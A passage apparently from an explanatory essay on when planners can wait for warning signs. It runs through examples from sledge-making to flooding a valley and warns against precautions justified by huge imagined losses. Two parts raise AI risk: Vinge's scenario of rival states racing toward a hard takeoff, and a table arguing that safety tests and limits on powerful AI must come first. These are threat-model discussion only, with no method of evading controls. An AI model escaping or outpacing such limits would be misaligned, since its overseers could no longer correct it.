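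Relations between governments may need even more preparation. Vinge thought that a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states spying on each other and taking growing risks in the final hours, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. An agreement to prevent this would need inspectors and some trust on both sides, and both usually take years to establish.

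The table sorts some decisions by whether the planner can wait for a signpost.

| Decision | Can it wait for a signpost? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many sledges to make this month | It doesn't need one | Nothing more than six months away affects the answer |
| Whether to pay for a plant's second stage | Yes | The company can check conditions before it pays |
| How much a household saves each month | Partly | It can change the amount later, but making up for missed years is expensive |
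| Whether to flood a valley | Only if the council can delay the project | Later information can't undo it |
| Backup records and manual controls | No | They have to exist before the computers fail |
| Safety tests and limits on a powerful AI system | No | In a hard takeoff there would be no time to add them |
| An agreement between rival states | No | Negotiation could take longer than the transition |

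The calculation for the hospital can be misused, because any precaution looks worthwhile if the harm it prevents is large enough. If human extinction is counted as a loss of a million billion pounds, a one in a billion chance of preventing it would justify spending a million pounds on almost anything, including measures that make extinction more likely. A planner needs some evidence that a precaution would work, and should prefer one she can reverse. The hospital can stop training its staff next year if the money would do more good elsewhere, whereas a country that dismantled its computer industry might take decades to rebuild it.
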